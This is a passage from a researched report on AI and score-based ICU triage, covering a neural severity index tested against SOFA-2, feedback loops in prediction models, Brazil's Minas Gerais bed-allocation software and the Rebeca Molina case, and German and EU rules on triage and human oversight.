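| Way of separating patients with equal SOFA-2 totals | Boston | Emory | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Age | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
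| APACHE II, an older severity score | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Highest lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Change in SOFA-2 since admission | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Networks trained on random outcomes | 0.45–0.58 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.45–0.57 |

The last row shows how well a useless network can do by chance. Lactate, which many doctors would look at first, did no better. The index was somewhat less accurate elsewhere than where it was trained, but it still did much better than the alternatives. One hour after admission, when many triage decisions have to be made, its figures were lower, ranging from 0.66 to 0.71.

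### Sixteen fewer survivors refused

Zhu and colleagues then simulated a shortage under the March 2020 Pittsburgh policy, using only its SOFA bands and leaving out the points for other illnesses. They compared SOFA-2 with a version of the index that ignored age, sex and weight, and each rule treated the same number of patients. In the moderate shortage, there were beds for everyone with a SOFA-2 below 9, which meant refusing 11% of patients in Boston, 21% at Emory and 27% in Pittsburgh. The table gives the number of refused patients, per 1,000, who actually survived. The first row is estimated from the share refused and the overall survival rate at each site.

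| Rule | Boston | Emory | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for everyone | 100 | 162 | 202 |
| SOFA-2 | 79 | 120 | 152 |
| The index | 63 | 104 | 138 |

Across the three sites, triage by the index refused 15.5 fewer eventual survivors per 1,000 patients than triage by SOFA-2. This is a real improvement, although either rule would still refuse many people who could have lived. Adding age to SOFA-2 gave about a quarter of the gain without a neural network.

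The result is less certain for other hospitals. Zhu and colleagues calculated the range in which a new hospital's result would probably fall. In a moderate shortage, it ran from 31 fewer survivors refused to no change, and in a mild shortage, from 49 fewer to 33 more. Any range based on only three sites would be wide, but a hospital that adopted the index today could not count on any benefit.

### Black patients and patients over 75

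Across the three sites, triage by SOFA-2 refused 13.0 more Black survivors than White survivors per 1,000 patients in each group. The index reduced this gap to 4.0 overall but widened it in Boston, from 8.9 to 16.5. Black survivors there were refused slightly less often than under SOFA-2, but refusals fell more among White survivors. The test included only 872 Black patients in Boston, and the index could plausibly have narrowed the gap there by as much as 15 per 1,000 or widened it by as much as 32.

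The policy's tie-breaker, which puts younger age groups first, also affected the gap. Zhu and colleagues repeated the simulation with a lottery instead, and their counts give these differences:

| Extra Black survivors refused, per 1,000 | Boston | Emory | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA-2 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| The index, younger patients first | 16.5 | −5.1 | 2.5 |
| The index, lottery | 21.2 | −1.2 | 22.0 |

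In Pittsburgh, the gap narrowed only when younger patients had priority, probably because the Black patients there were younger. With a lottery, the gap was wider than under SOFA-2. Much of the apparent gain in fairness at that site therefore came from the age rule.

Older patients did worse under the index with the age rule. In Pittsburgh, it refused a bed to 255 survivors over 75 for every 1,000 patients of that age, compared with 88 under SOFA-2. The band cut-offs came from Boston, so in Pittsburgh the beds ran out partway through a band, and the age rule determined who in that band got one. With a lottery instead, the figure for patients over 75 was 100, and the number of survivors refused overall rose only from 138 to 143 per 1,000. A hospital could protect its oldest patients while refusing few additional survivors, but in Pittsburgh it would have lost the improvement for Black patients.

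### A different answer an hour later

The index changed the triage decision for nearly 4% of patients from one hour to the next, compared with 0.6% under SOFA-2. In a hospital with 1,000 such patients, the decision to give or refuse a bed would change for about 38 within an hour. Some of these changes reflect real improvement or decline, but others come from a single odd reading or a small change in the score of a patient close to the cut-off.

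SOFA-2 looks steady partly because, in this study, it used each patient's worst values since shortly before admission, so a total could rise from hour to hour but never fall, whereas the index uses each hour's values. Averaging the index over three hours halved the changes, to about 2%, but also makes it slower to reflect a sudden decline in a patient's condition.

Under the Pittsburgh policy, staff review the list twice a day, so they would not act on every change. Still, refusing a patient at two o'clock who would have been admitted at three is hard to defend to the family, especially if nobody can say which measurement made the difference.

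### What "survivors refused" leaves out

Every patient in the three hospital systems received intensive care, so the records, like those behind the ECMO scores, don't show how many would have survived without it. A survivor whom a triage rule would have refused might have recovered on a ward, and refusing that patient would not have caused a death. Suppose that triage by SOFA-2 would refuse beds to 117 survivors, 60% of whom would die without one, and triage by the index would refuse beds to 101, 75% of whom would die. Using the index would refuse beds to fewer survivors but cause about 76 deaths instead of 70.

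The error could also be in the opposite direction. In a separate simulation, Zhu and colleagues used the index to pick the half of patients at highest risk among those with a SOFA-2 of 6 or more. In Boston, 58% of the patients it picked were on ventilators, compared with 76% of those picked by SOFA-2. If the patients whom the index ranks last depend less on machines to stay alive, more of them might survive a refusal. But if the hospital is short of ventilators, refusing patients who are not on one does not free any for others.

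SOFA-2 was also at a disadvantage. The records lacked some of the data it needs, so Zhu and colleagues left out its rules for urine output, sedation, delirium, ECMO and mechanical heart support.

### Forecasts that help to come true

Kent and colleagues raised the more basic problem that records can seem to confirm a poor outlook because doctors treated the patient less aggressively. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that the forecast can harm knowledge even when it was right. If the patient would have died anyway, withdrawing treatment changed only how they died, but nobody can now find out whether continued treatment would have saved them.

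Zhu and colleagues removed patients who died without any recorded fluids or blood-pressure drugs, because these patients probably received only comfort care. They could not remove everyone whose treatment was stopped later. Their outcome also includes discharge to a hospice, which depends on the family's and doctor's decision as well as on the illness. At Emory, 796 of the 1,974 bad outcomes (40%) were hospice discharges. The index therefore partly predicts decisions to stop treatment.

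The problem grows once a hospital acts on the forecasts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and look more accurate because of that harm. In their simplest case, a hospital that used to treat everyone starts to reserve the treatment for patients with a good forecast, even though it helps everyone to some degree.

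Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with mild lung damage and 100 with severe damage. A model correctly predicts that 80% of the mild group and 40% of the severe group would survive on a ventilator. The hospital then refuses ventilators to the severe group, and only 10% of them survive.

| | Mild group survives | Severe group survives | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a ventilator | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.71 |
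| Only the mild group has one | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.85 |

Thirty more people have died, but the model's AUROC has risen because it now separates survivors from non-survivors better. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would consider this a success. In a real shortage, the freed ventilators would go to other patients, which might justify the additional deaths, but the higher AUROC is not evidence for or against that.

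A calibration check does reveal a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival in the severe group and only 10% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that stays calibrated after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions has not changed outcomes. The usual response to poor calibration, however, is to retrain the model on the latest data. This lowers the estimate for the severe group to 10% and makes the refusals look better justified than before.

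*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a feedback loop in ECMO triage. A model gives a patient with severe ARDS and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the centre refuses ECMO to anyone below 10%. Every such patient then goes without ECMO and dies. When the centre updates the model, the estimate drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved a great deal in the meantime, but the records cannot show that because no patient of this kind has received it.

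A useful warning can also count as a mistake, for example when a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will soon collapse and staff prevent it. Measured accuracy can therefore fall when a model helps patients and rise when it harms them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This leaves less data, and under a strict triage rule doctors would treat very few patients with a poor forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, or trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or not. Such a trial would measure deaths directly, which no simulation from old records can do. But it can take years, and crisis rules may be in force for only a few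 weeks.

### Better forecasts against checkable reasons

The first argument for the index is that SOFA-2 would refuse some patients who would have lived. Choosing SOFA-2 because everyone can read it means turning some of these patients away, and they would never know. SOFA-2 also offers less of an explanation than it seems to. A family can check that the points add up to 9, but the total does not explain why their relative should go after someone with an 8, and the ranking can be wrong. Researchers can also test an opaque index for bias without knowing how it works internally. Miller and colleagues found SOFA's error for Black patients by comparing death rates, and the same method works on a neural network.

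Readable scores are easier to check and correct, though. If someone types a platelet count of 9,000 instead of 90,000, a nurse looking at the SOFA table will see four points for clotting and ask why. In the index, nobody can see how much the same slip changes the result. The index also replaces a missing value with the patient's last one or, if there is none, a typical value from Boston, so two patients might be ranked by a blood test that one of them never had. Critics of SOFA could point to creatinine as a cause of its racial error, and Colorado changed the score. The index uses creatinine too, but as one of 43 interacting items, so researchers could measure a gap between groups of patients without knowing what to remove.

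Appeals would also lose most of their purpose. Where a family can challenge only the calculation, as with an initial refusal under the Pittsburgh policy, staff could rerun the program, but it would give the same answer.

So far, the evidence doesn't show that a hospital has to give up readability to treat more survivors. Zhu and colleagues compared their index with SOFA-2, age, lactate and one older score, but not with a decision tree fitted to the same patients. The trees at Montefiore suggest that a readable rule can do much better than SOFA bands. Until someone runs that comparison, nobody knows how much of the gain of 15.5 survivors per 1,000 would be lost by using a readable rule. That possible gain is not a count of lives saved, and it might be zero at the next hospital. It is too little to justify refusals that staff cannot check. If a randomised trial found that the index saved 15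 lives per 1,000 and that no readable rule came close, insisting on readability would be much harder to defend.

A hospital could also keep using SOFA-2 to sort patients into bands and use the index, instead of age or a lottery, only to rank patients within a band. Families of patients who lose a lottery get no medical reason either, so using the index would not deprive them of one. The benefit might be small. When Zhu and colleagues chose patients for a simulated drug trial, using the index only to break SOFA-2 ties reduced the number of patients needed by 6%, compared with 27% when they used the index alone. They did not test the combination for triage. A lottery also gives every patient in the band the same chance, and people who value that will not give it up for a slightly better forecast.

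## Minas Gerais: a priority score for intensive-care beds

Zhu and colleagues tested their index on old records, but some Brazilian states already use software to rank patients waiting for a bed. Brazil's Unified Health System (SUS) offers free hospital care to everyone and has been short of intensive-care beds for years. Minas Gerais, a state of 21 million people, replaced its bed-allocation software in May 2026. A few weeks later, a woman died after waiting about five days for an ICU bed, and her family blames the score the new system gave her.

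### How a patient gets a bed

A small Brazilian hospital that cannot treat a patient has to ask for a place elsewhere. The treating doctor files a request with a regulation centre, where regulating doctors assess it and send it to a hospital, which can accept or refuse the patient. Veras (2024) describes these steps in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte in a doctoral thesis, *Os impactos do Escore Unificado de Priorização (EUP) na regulação do acesso*, and Minas Gerais uses much the same ones.

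The regulating doctor's role resembles that of the triage officer in the Pittsburgh policy, but it operates all year and includes choosing where the patient goes. The receiving hospital can refuse, so a high place in the queue does not guarantee a bed. Families can also ask a judge to order an admission. Veras cites research that judges issuing such orders consider only the patient in the case, not the others in the queue, so a bed may go to someone who could have waited.

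Minas Gerais used to run 13 regional centres on SUSfácil, a program introduced in 2006. The centres handled more than 1.1 million patients in 2024, according to *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, an October 2025 release from Agência Minas, the state government's news agency.

### What changed on 19 May 2026

The new system, Core Saúde MG, requires staff to fill in fields about each patient's condition. According to Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, the software turns these data into priority indicators that help sort patients by severity. It also tracks how long a request waits for a regulating doctor and how long the receiving hospital takes to consider it. A map of beds, updated three times a day, replaces older information about free beds.

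According to Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, published a month after the launch, the software makes a first classification, and regulating doctors then reassess every request, considering the patient's severity, the type of care needed and the beds available. On this account, the score only informs the doctors' decision.

Core was receiving about 4,500 requests a day by then. If reassessing each one took five minutes, the work would require about 16 doctors on duty at all times. In January the state had advertised three posts for regulating doctors at its new centre in Belo Horizonte, the state capital, with a reserve list for later vacancies, according to Agência Minas' *Saúde prorroga inscrições para médicos reguladores em Minas Gerais*. Other regulating doctors presumably share the work, but the announcements of Core's first results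 do not give the number on duty.

The state reports that the average time in the regulation queue fell from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes, according to Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública*. An average over thousands of requests can fall while a few patients still wait for days, and this one may not include the time a receiving hospital takes to answer.

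The state also says that deaths fell by 36% from the same period a year earlier. Daily requests rose by 80%, from about 2,500 to 4,500. If both figures cover the same kind of patient, deaths per request fell by almost two-thirds in a month, far more than new software could plausibly achieve. More likely, Core records requests that SUSfácil missed, or the two systems count deaths differently. The state did not publish the number of deaths or say whether the patients died in the queue or in hospital.

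In the first days of Core, requests rose by 17.6% and admissions by only 6.1%. The daily gap between them grew from about 630 to about 970. Some of the patients who were not admitted may have recovered, and others may have died or still been waiting.

### Whether the score uses AI

In October 2025 the state health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, said that the planned system would use AI to filter and match data to find a suitable bed faster. By March 2026 he was describing a wider role for AI, including helping staff to triage cases. He added that AI "does not replace the doctor", according to Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*. The agency's three June reports on Core refer to modern technologies, clinical protocols and priority indicators, but do not mention AI.

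The state planned to use AI to search for beds and support triage, but it has not said that AI produces the priority score. The score could be a fixed table of points, like SOFA, or a model trained on past patients. The difference matters legally because Brazil's medical council has a rule on doctors' use of AI. It matters less to a patient waiting for a bed, because if doctors cannot depart from the score, a fixed table constrains them as much as a trained model would.

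### The score in Rio Grande do Norte

Minas Gerais developed its plans with LAIS, a health-technology laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte. LAIS had built the RegulaRN platform in 2020. Rio Grande do Norte used it to allocate COVID-19 beds and later extended it to other care. Since June 2020, RegulaRN has automatically calculated a Unified Prioritisation Score (EUP, its Portuguese initials).

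The medical council of another state, Pernambuco, designed the EUP by adapting a scale that White and colleagues published in 2009, a forerunner of the Pittsburgh points. The EUP adds 1 to 4 points for a simplified SOFA to 1 to 4 points for long-term health, so totals run from 2 to 8. The simplified SOFA uses a fingertip oxygen reading instead of a blood test, and staff can check for jaundice by eye, which suits hospitals with few laboratory services. For patients over 60, the long-term points come from the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very active) to 8 (completely dependent and near the end of life). For younger patients, they come from the Charlson index, which assigns points to each illness on a list.

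Suppose Antônio, who is 71, has pneumonia. He needs help with shopping and heavy housework, which puts him at level 5 on the frailty scale.

| | Friday | Saturday | Points on Friday | Points on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Coma scale 14 | 14 before sedation | 1 | 1 |
| Circulation | Low blood pressure, no drugs | The same | 1 | 1 |
| Lungs | Nasal oxygen, 5 litres a minute | Ventilator, over 40% oxygen | 2 | 4 |
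| Clotting | 140,000 platelets | 90,000 platelets | 1 | 2 |
| Liver | No jaundice | No jaundice | 1 | 1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine 1.5 | Creatinine 3.6 | 1 | 3 |
| **Simplified SOFA** | | | **7** | **12** |
| EUP points for SOFA | | | 2 | 3 |
| EUP points for frailty | | | 3 | 3 |
| **EUP** | | | **5** | **6** |

A higher EUP means a lower priority for intensive care, so Antônio moves back in the queue as he gets sicker. If he had only well-controlled health problems and walked regularly, his frailty points would drop from 3 to 1 and his Friday total from 5 to 3. Veras writes that patients with the highest scores should receive palliative care instead of an ICU bed. Under the Pittsburgh policy, by contrast, the lowest-priority patients stay on the list.

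The Charlson index causes a different problem for younger patients. It gives AIDS 6 points, the same as a cancer that has spread, which is enough on its own for the full 4 long-term points. The index dates from the 1980s, and AIDS treatment has improved greatly since then, so the score probably understates these patients' chances of survival.

Core appears to work the other way round. The state says that it classifies patients by severity, and the Molina family says that a higher number meant a better place in the queue. Saturday's results would have moved Antônio forward in such a system. Minas Gerais turned to LAIS for expertise, but that partnership does not show that Core uses the EUP.

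### What the thesis and the audit found

Veras compared patients who entered intensive care in the 50 days before Rio Grande do Norte adopted the EUP with those who entered in the weeks after. The death rate fell from 59.3% to 47.6%, a difference too large to be due to chance. Veras concludes that the score improved the use of beds and probably saved lives. Veras worked with the laboratory that built RegulaRN and lists the platform among the software registrations related to the thesis.

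The evidence for saved lives is weak because every one of the 2,338 patients had already reached an ICU bed. A score that gives priority to people with a better outlook will lower the death rate inside the unit even if it saves nobody, since the patients it turns away die elsewhere. The thesis's own counts show how strongly deaths depended on the score:

| EUP | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 837 | 39% |
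| 4 | 281 | 53% |
| 5–6 | 408 | 60% |
| 7–8 | 48 | 71% |
| No score (before the change) | 764 | 59% |

A unit that admitted only patients with a score of 2 or 3 would therefore have a far lower death rate than one that admitted only patients with 5 or 6, even if both treated their patients equally well. Death rates fell within each age group, from 69% to 54% among the over-60s by the last period, so a shift towards younger patients cannot explain all of the improvement. But doctors may have admitted healthier people of every age. Treatment was also improving. Six days before the score came into use, a large British trial reported that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients.

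Veras matched patients from the two periods on age, waiting time and length of stay to make the comparison fairer. None of these measures how sick a patient was on arrival, and length of stay depends partly on whether the patient lived. To find out whether the EUP saved lives, researchers would need the outcomes of everyone who asked for a bed, including those who never got one.

Rio Grande do Norte's audit court (TCE/RN) checked the platform between April and August 2024 and signed its report, *Auditoria de conformidade no Sistema de Regulação de Leitos*, that December. Auditors simulated requests on a test copy, interviewed staff and visited the regulation centre and a hospital. They found that the software followed the state's written protocols and had greatly improved the service. However, the contract covered only the platform's development and was due to end that year. The university's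 computers and project scholarship holders kept the platform running without an agreed standard of service.

The auditors also found no security policy, no proper controls on privileged accounts and no secure process for backing up data. These faults could affect who gets a bed. The auditors warned that although the software followed the protocols correctly, someone who manipulated the data could still break them. None of the audit's ten findings concerns how often regulating doctors departed from the score, and the software's correct use of the protocols doesn't show that they chose the right patients.

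### Rebeca Molina's five days

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, entered hospital on 2 June 2026 with what doctors believed were gallstones, according to Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, which draws on reporting by the Brazilian outlet MG1. She ended up in a hospital in São João Nepomuceno, a small town in the south-east of Minas Gerais, where her condition quickly worsened. Her family says that she waited five days for an ICU bed and that they went to court to speed up the transfer. The bed was about 300 kilometres away, and she died hours after reaching it.

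Molina's twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, a lawyer, told MG1 that Molina should have been a 10, but the system "only accepted her as a 6.8". IBTimes UK quotes her as saying that patients with 6.9 or 8 went ahead of her sister, and that the system would not accept a higher severity even as staff kept entering new test results. In her view, Core had taken the decision about whether a patient was seriously ill away from the doctor at the bedside.

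The state health department disputes that Core fundamentally changed how patients get beds. It told MG1 that staff registered Molina immediately and that the choice of bed depends on both clinical needs and distance. In its general description of Core, the department also says that regulating doctors make the final assessment. Neither Gizmodo nor IBTimes UK reports a direct answer from the state about the 6.8.

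The department's defence is stronger than it may sound to a grieving family, because a score of 10 would not have created a bed if no suitable one was free. People also died waiting under older arrangements. Tribuna de Minas' *Justiça determina indenização de R$ 140 mil a filhos de mulher* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court awarded R$140,000 to the children of a woman with leukaemia who had died in an urgent-care unit despite a judge's order to transfer her. Her death probably predates Core, since compensation cases usually take years.

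The 6.8 score in the Molina case comes from her family, and the state has not confirmed it or explained the scale. No public evidence shows whether a regulating doctor reviewed the score, whether anyone could have raised it, or whether a patient in less danger got a bed that would have suited Molina. Her recorded cause of death is septic shock, in which an infection causes blood pressure to collapse, and doctors were still investigating other conditions, such as botulism. Delay is dangerous in septic shock, so an earlier transfer might well have helped, but nobody has established that it would have saved her. IBTimes UK reports that the family is suing over the death, while Gizmodo mentions only the earlier court action to get her transferred.

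### The lawsuit and the hearing

On 9 June the city of Juiz de Fora, whose hospitals serve the region around São João Nepomuceno, sued the state over Core. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026), the city said that the state had not properly transferred the data from SUSfácil, which made queues hard to manage, and that Core was sending patients to more distant towns, away from their families. It also said that more than 700 patients had reached its hospitals within days through informal routes. It asked the court to make the state restore normal referrals and investigate the effects of the change. The state attorney's office declined to comment, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

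If the 700 arrivals resulted from Core, they undermine the ranking, because a patient whose doctor phones a friendly hospital may get a bed before someone with a higher score. But the city also contributes to the region's shortages. *Com dívida de R$ 43,4 milhões e crise nos hospitais do SUS* (Lima, 2026) reports that prosecutors sued the city on 23 November over its debt of R$43.4 million to private hospitals that treat SUS patients, after stoppages had already disrupted care. Some delays that people attribute to the software may have happened because hospitals weren't paid.

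The state legislature's human rights committee held a hearing on Core on 1 July. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports the testimony of Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor who used to coordinate SUSfácil in the Belo Horizonte area. He said regulating doctors had taken no part in developing Core and had received too little training. He also said he knew of patients whom Core had sent to hospitals that could not treat them. The State Health Council had recommended starting in regions with less demand, but the health department launched Core without that gradual start. Bella Gonçalves, the legislator who requested the hearing, said the state had presented no tests showing that Core was safe.

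Josely Ramos Pontes, a public prosecutor for health, said that Core held inconsistent information about which procedures each hospital could perform. Prosecutors also could not see some indicators, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a place. An earlier agreement published by MPMG, the state prosecutors' office, let them look up individual patients in SUSfácil by name or registration number, but this was little help in counting deaths across the queue.

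Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She defended the state's record, citing a 30% increase in ICU beds in recent years. She acknowledged that staff without a degree had at times done work related to regulation, but said this was not the department's current model. Her admission matters because the state's main safeguard against a wrong score is that a doctor reassesses every request.

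### Who could change the score, how fast, and with what record

A detailed log of Molina's request could settle much of the dispute. If it showed that a regulating doctor read her new test results each day, could have moved her up the queue, and left her where she was because other patients were in greater danger, then a doctor made the decision, rightly or wrongly, with the score as a guide. If it showed that nobody could change the 6.8, or that no regulating doctor opened the file until the fourth day, then her place in the queue in effect depended on the score alone.

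Different people may have the power to change a score. A treating doctor might be able only to enter new results and wait for the software to recalculate. A regulating doctor might be able to change the number, or send the patient first without changing it. The log would also have to cover technical staff with privileged accounts, since the audit in Rio Grande do Norte found poor control over such accounts.

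A doctor who may override the score has little control over the decision if they don't see a worsening patient until the next morning. With three updates a day, staff would have had about 15 new bed maps to consider during Molina's five days. For each one, an investigator would want to know which suitable ICU beds were free, who got them, and what Molina's score was at the time.

An override needs a record of the old and new scores, the time, the person responsible and the reason. Researchers cannot get this from the public data on RegulaRN. The *RegulaRN Leitos Gerais dataset* (2024) gives each patient's EUP, SOFA, type of bed, length of stay and outcome in the bed, but has no field for a change of score or a death in the queue.

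Even if every override were recorded, a low rate, such as 2% of Core's classifications, could mean either that the score is very good or that the regulating doctors are too busy to question it. Comparing quiet and busy shifts would help to show which. If doctors changed 12% of classifications on quiet nights and 2% when requests piled up, they were probably accepting many classifications without question on the busy shifts, when a wrong decision is most likely to leave someone without a bed.

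## Laws on who may decide: Germany, the EU, the United States and Brazil

If a doctor accepts a wrong risk score, a court may have to decide who is responsible and what the patient could have demanded. Germany, the European Union, the United States and Brazil all have rules that bear on these questions. German lawmakers tried to set the medical criteria, the EU regulates software and personal data, the American rule covers unfair treatment, and the Brazilian rule covers doctors.

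An invented case shows how far each of these laws reaches. Paul, who is 58, has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak. At two in the morning, he and two other patients with pneumonia need the hospital's only free ICU bed. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech, and Paul gets 1. His total of 11 adds 2 points to his SOFA score, although his brain is working as well as it ever has. He scores 9 and the other two score 8, so the hospital's software lists him last. Without those 2 points, he would have scored 7 and come first. The only doctor on duty follows the list, and Paul dies on the ward two days later.

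### Germany: the duty to protect disabled patients

When COVID-19 arrived, Germany had no statute on triage, only recommendations from medical societies. A group of people with disabilities, most of whom needed daily help, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law did not protect them. The court's *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) summarises its order of 16 December 2021, which upheld their complaint. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. Parliament can usually choose how to protect disabled people, but the court held that it must act when their lives are at risk and they cannot protect themselves.

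Medical experts had told the court that intensive-care decisions can involve subjective elements, and that professionals often misjudge the lives of disabled people. The intensive-care association DIVI had expressly ruled out disability as a reason for low priority. But its recommendations, which were not legally binding, counted frailty and other serious illnesses against a patient, and the court feared that doctors would confuse these with disability.

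The court accepted survival as a criterion, provided that it means only surviving the acute illness. It let parliament choose the safeguards, such as fixed criteria, a second decision-maker, written records or staff training, and noted that the attending doctors keep final responsibility for medical evaluations. The headnotes to the full order, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), extend the protection to indirect disadvantage. Paul's case is an example, because SOFA has no entry for disability but adds 2 points to his score for being unable to speak, which lowers his priority.

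### What section 5c required

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The section applied only when an infectious disease had contributed to the shortage, so it would have covered Paul during a flu wave but not on an ordinary night. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only the patient's current, short-term probability of survival. The statute expressly ruled out disability, age and frailty as criteria.

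Under the German statute, Ruth would have got the bed that the three patients were competing for earlier, because her chance of survival was the highest, at 80%, and her age, 74, would not have counted against her. The 2020 Pittsburgh rules would have broken the statute by giving points for a life expectancy of under a year and by using age as a tie-breaker.

Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a law tutor's case note, explains that if they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided. A score could inform the two doctors but could not replace their examinations. The doctor who was alone with Paul would have broken the rule whether or not she followed the list. Two doctors examining him might well have noticed that his silence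 was lifelong.

Section 5c also forbade staff to take a bed or ventilator from one patient and give it to another, which the Pittsburgh and New York plans allowed. Germany's disability council defends the ban in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It says that doctors must not stop treatment that still makes medical sense because someone else supposedly has a better short-term chance. The ban would have protected Paul once he had a bed. It would also have stopped the morning team from giving him the bed that another patient got by mistake, even if they had discovered the mistake at seven o'clock.

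### The 2025 ruling against the statute

Fourteen intensive and emergency care doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c, and the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour on 23 September 2025. The official notice in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c void and incompatible with Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation.

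The court reasoned that freedom of occupation includes a doctor's freedom to decide whether and how to treat a patient without outside instructions on medical matters, and that section 5c restricted this freedom. A statute may restrict it only if the legislature has the power to pass that statute. In Germany, the sixteen states legislate on whatever the Basic Law does not assign to the federal parliament.

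The federal government can pass measures against communicable diseases, but the court held that these must aim to contain or prevent disease, as Alpmann Schmidt's extracts from the ruling show. Section 5c did neither, since it only set out whom doctors should treat when beds ran short, including patients who did not have the infection. The court also rejected the argument that a pandemic needs one national rule because it crosses state borders. A uniform rule might be more practical, but nothing showed that the states could not make their own. Two of the eight judges dissented.

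The court decided the case on the lack of federal power, so it did not rule on whether the survival criterion, the two-doctor rule or the ban on reallocation was acceptable in itself. It rejected the claim that triage rules violate doctors' consciences because the doctors had described their general work rather than specific treatment decisions. The disability council points out that the 2021 duty still stands, and argues that doctors' professional freedom must give way to the right to life and to protection from disadvantage.

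The void statute is treated as if it had never existed, and the states have been slow to replace it. Wahlen (2025), in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, asked the Berlin government which interim rules applied there. The government named none. It said that Berlin had no triage situation at the time and that all sixteen states should have the same rules.

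In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a triage statute to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. They also commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it themselves or need a federal law, according to their minutes (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). No state appears to have passed one by early December 2026. Five years after the court ordered parliament to act, German doctors again have only professional guidance, which the court had found insufficient.

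The disability council wants the next statute to go further than section 5c and forbid doctors to compare patients' chances of survival once they have found that each has a real chance with intensive care. Ruth, Daniel and Maria would then have equal claims, and doctors could at most use a score to identify patients with no real prospect of survival. This would protect people like Paul from errors of a point or two. It would also mean more deaths, because a patient with a 35% chance would have the same claim to the bed as one with 80%. The council does not say how doctors should choose between patients with equal claims. It also proposes that hospitals appoint a representative for disabled patients to watch for stereotyped assumptions in triage decisions.

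### Who would answer for Paul's death in Germany today

*Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), by the German law firm Heuking, explains what the ruling means for liability. Prosecutors can no longer base a charge on a breach of section 5c. Doctors decide at their own discretion, within their duty of care, and may not apply the old criteria mechanically if that would contradict good medical care. They can still face criminal charges for falling below professional standards, even if they relied on the probability of survival.

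The list would therefore be a weak defence for the doctor on Paul's ward, because a careful doctor would have asked why a patient who was awake scored 11 on a coma scale. Paul's family could also sue the hospital, but they would normally have to prove that he would have lived if he had got the bed. German law shifts that burden to the defendant only when the medical error was gross. The family of someone who was already very ill may therefore lose even if the court accepts that the ranking was wrong.

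### The EU: high-risk software and solely automated decisions

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage" as high-risk, along with AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. The second category would probably include a state bed-allocation system like Core if one operated in the EU. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably does not cover software that adds up Paul's SOFA points. It would cover Zhu and colleagues' index, which neural networks learned from patient records.

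Article 14 of the Act is about human oversight. The maker of a high-risk system has to design it so that the people in charge can do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

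The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help investigators in a dispute like the one over Rebeca Molina's score.

These duties make an override possible but do not require anyone to reconsider a particular ranking. The Act requires two people to confirm certain facial-recognition matches before police act on them, but it has no such rule for triage. A hospital that trained the night doctor and gave her an override button could satisfy Article 14 even if she never had time to use it.

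Article 14 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, which can include medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Once the rules apply, Article 86 will let a patient ask the hospital to explain the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for that decision.

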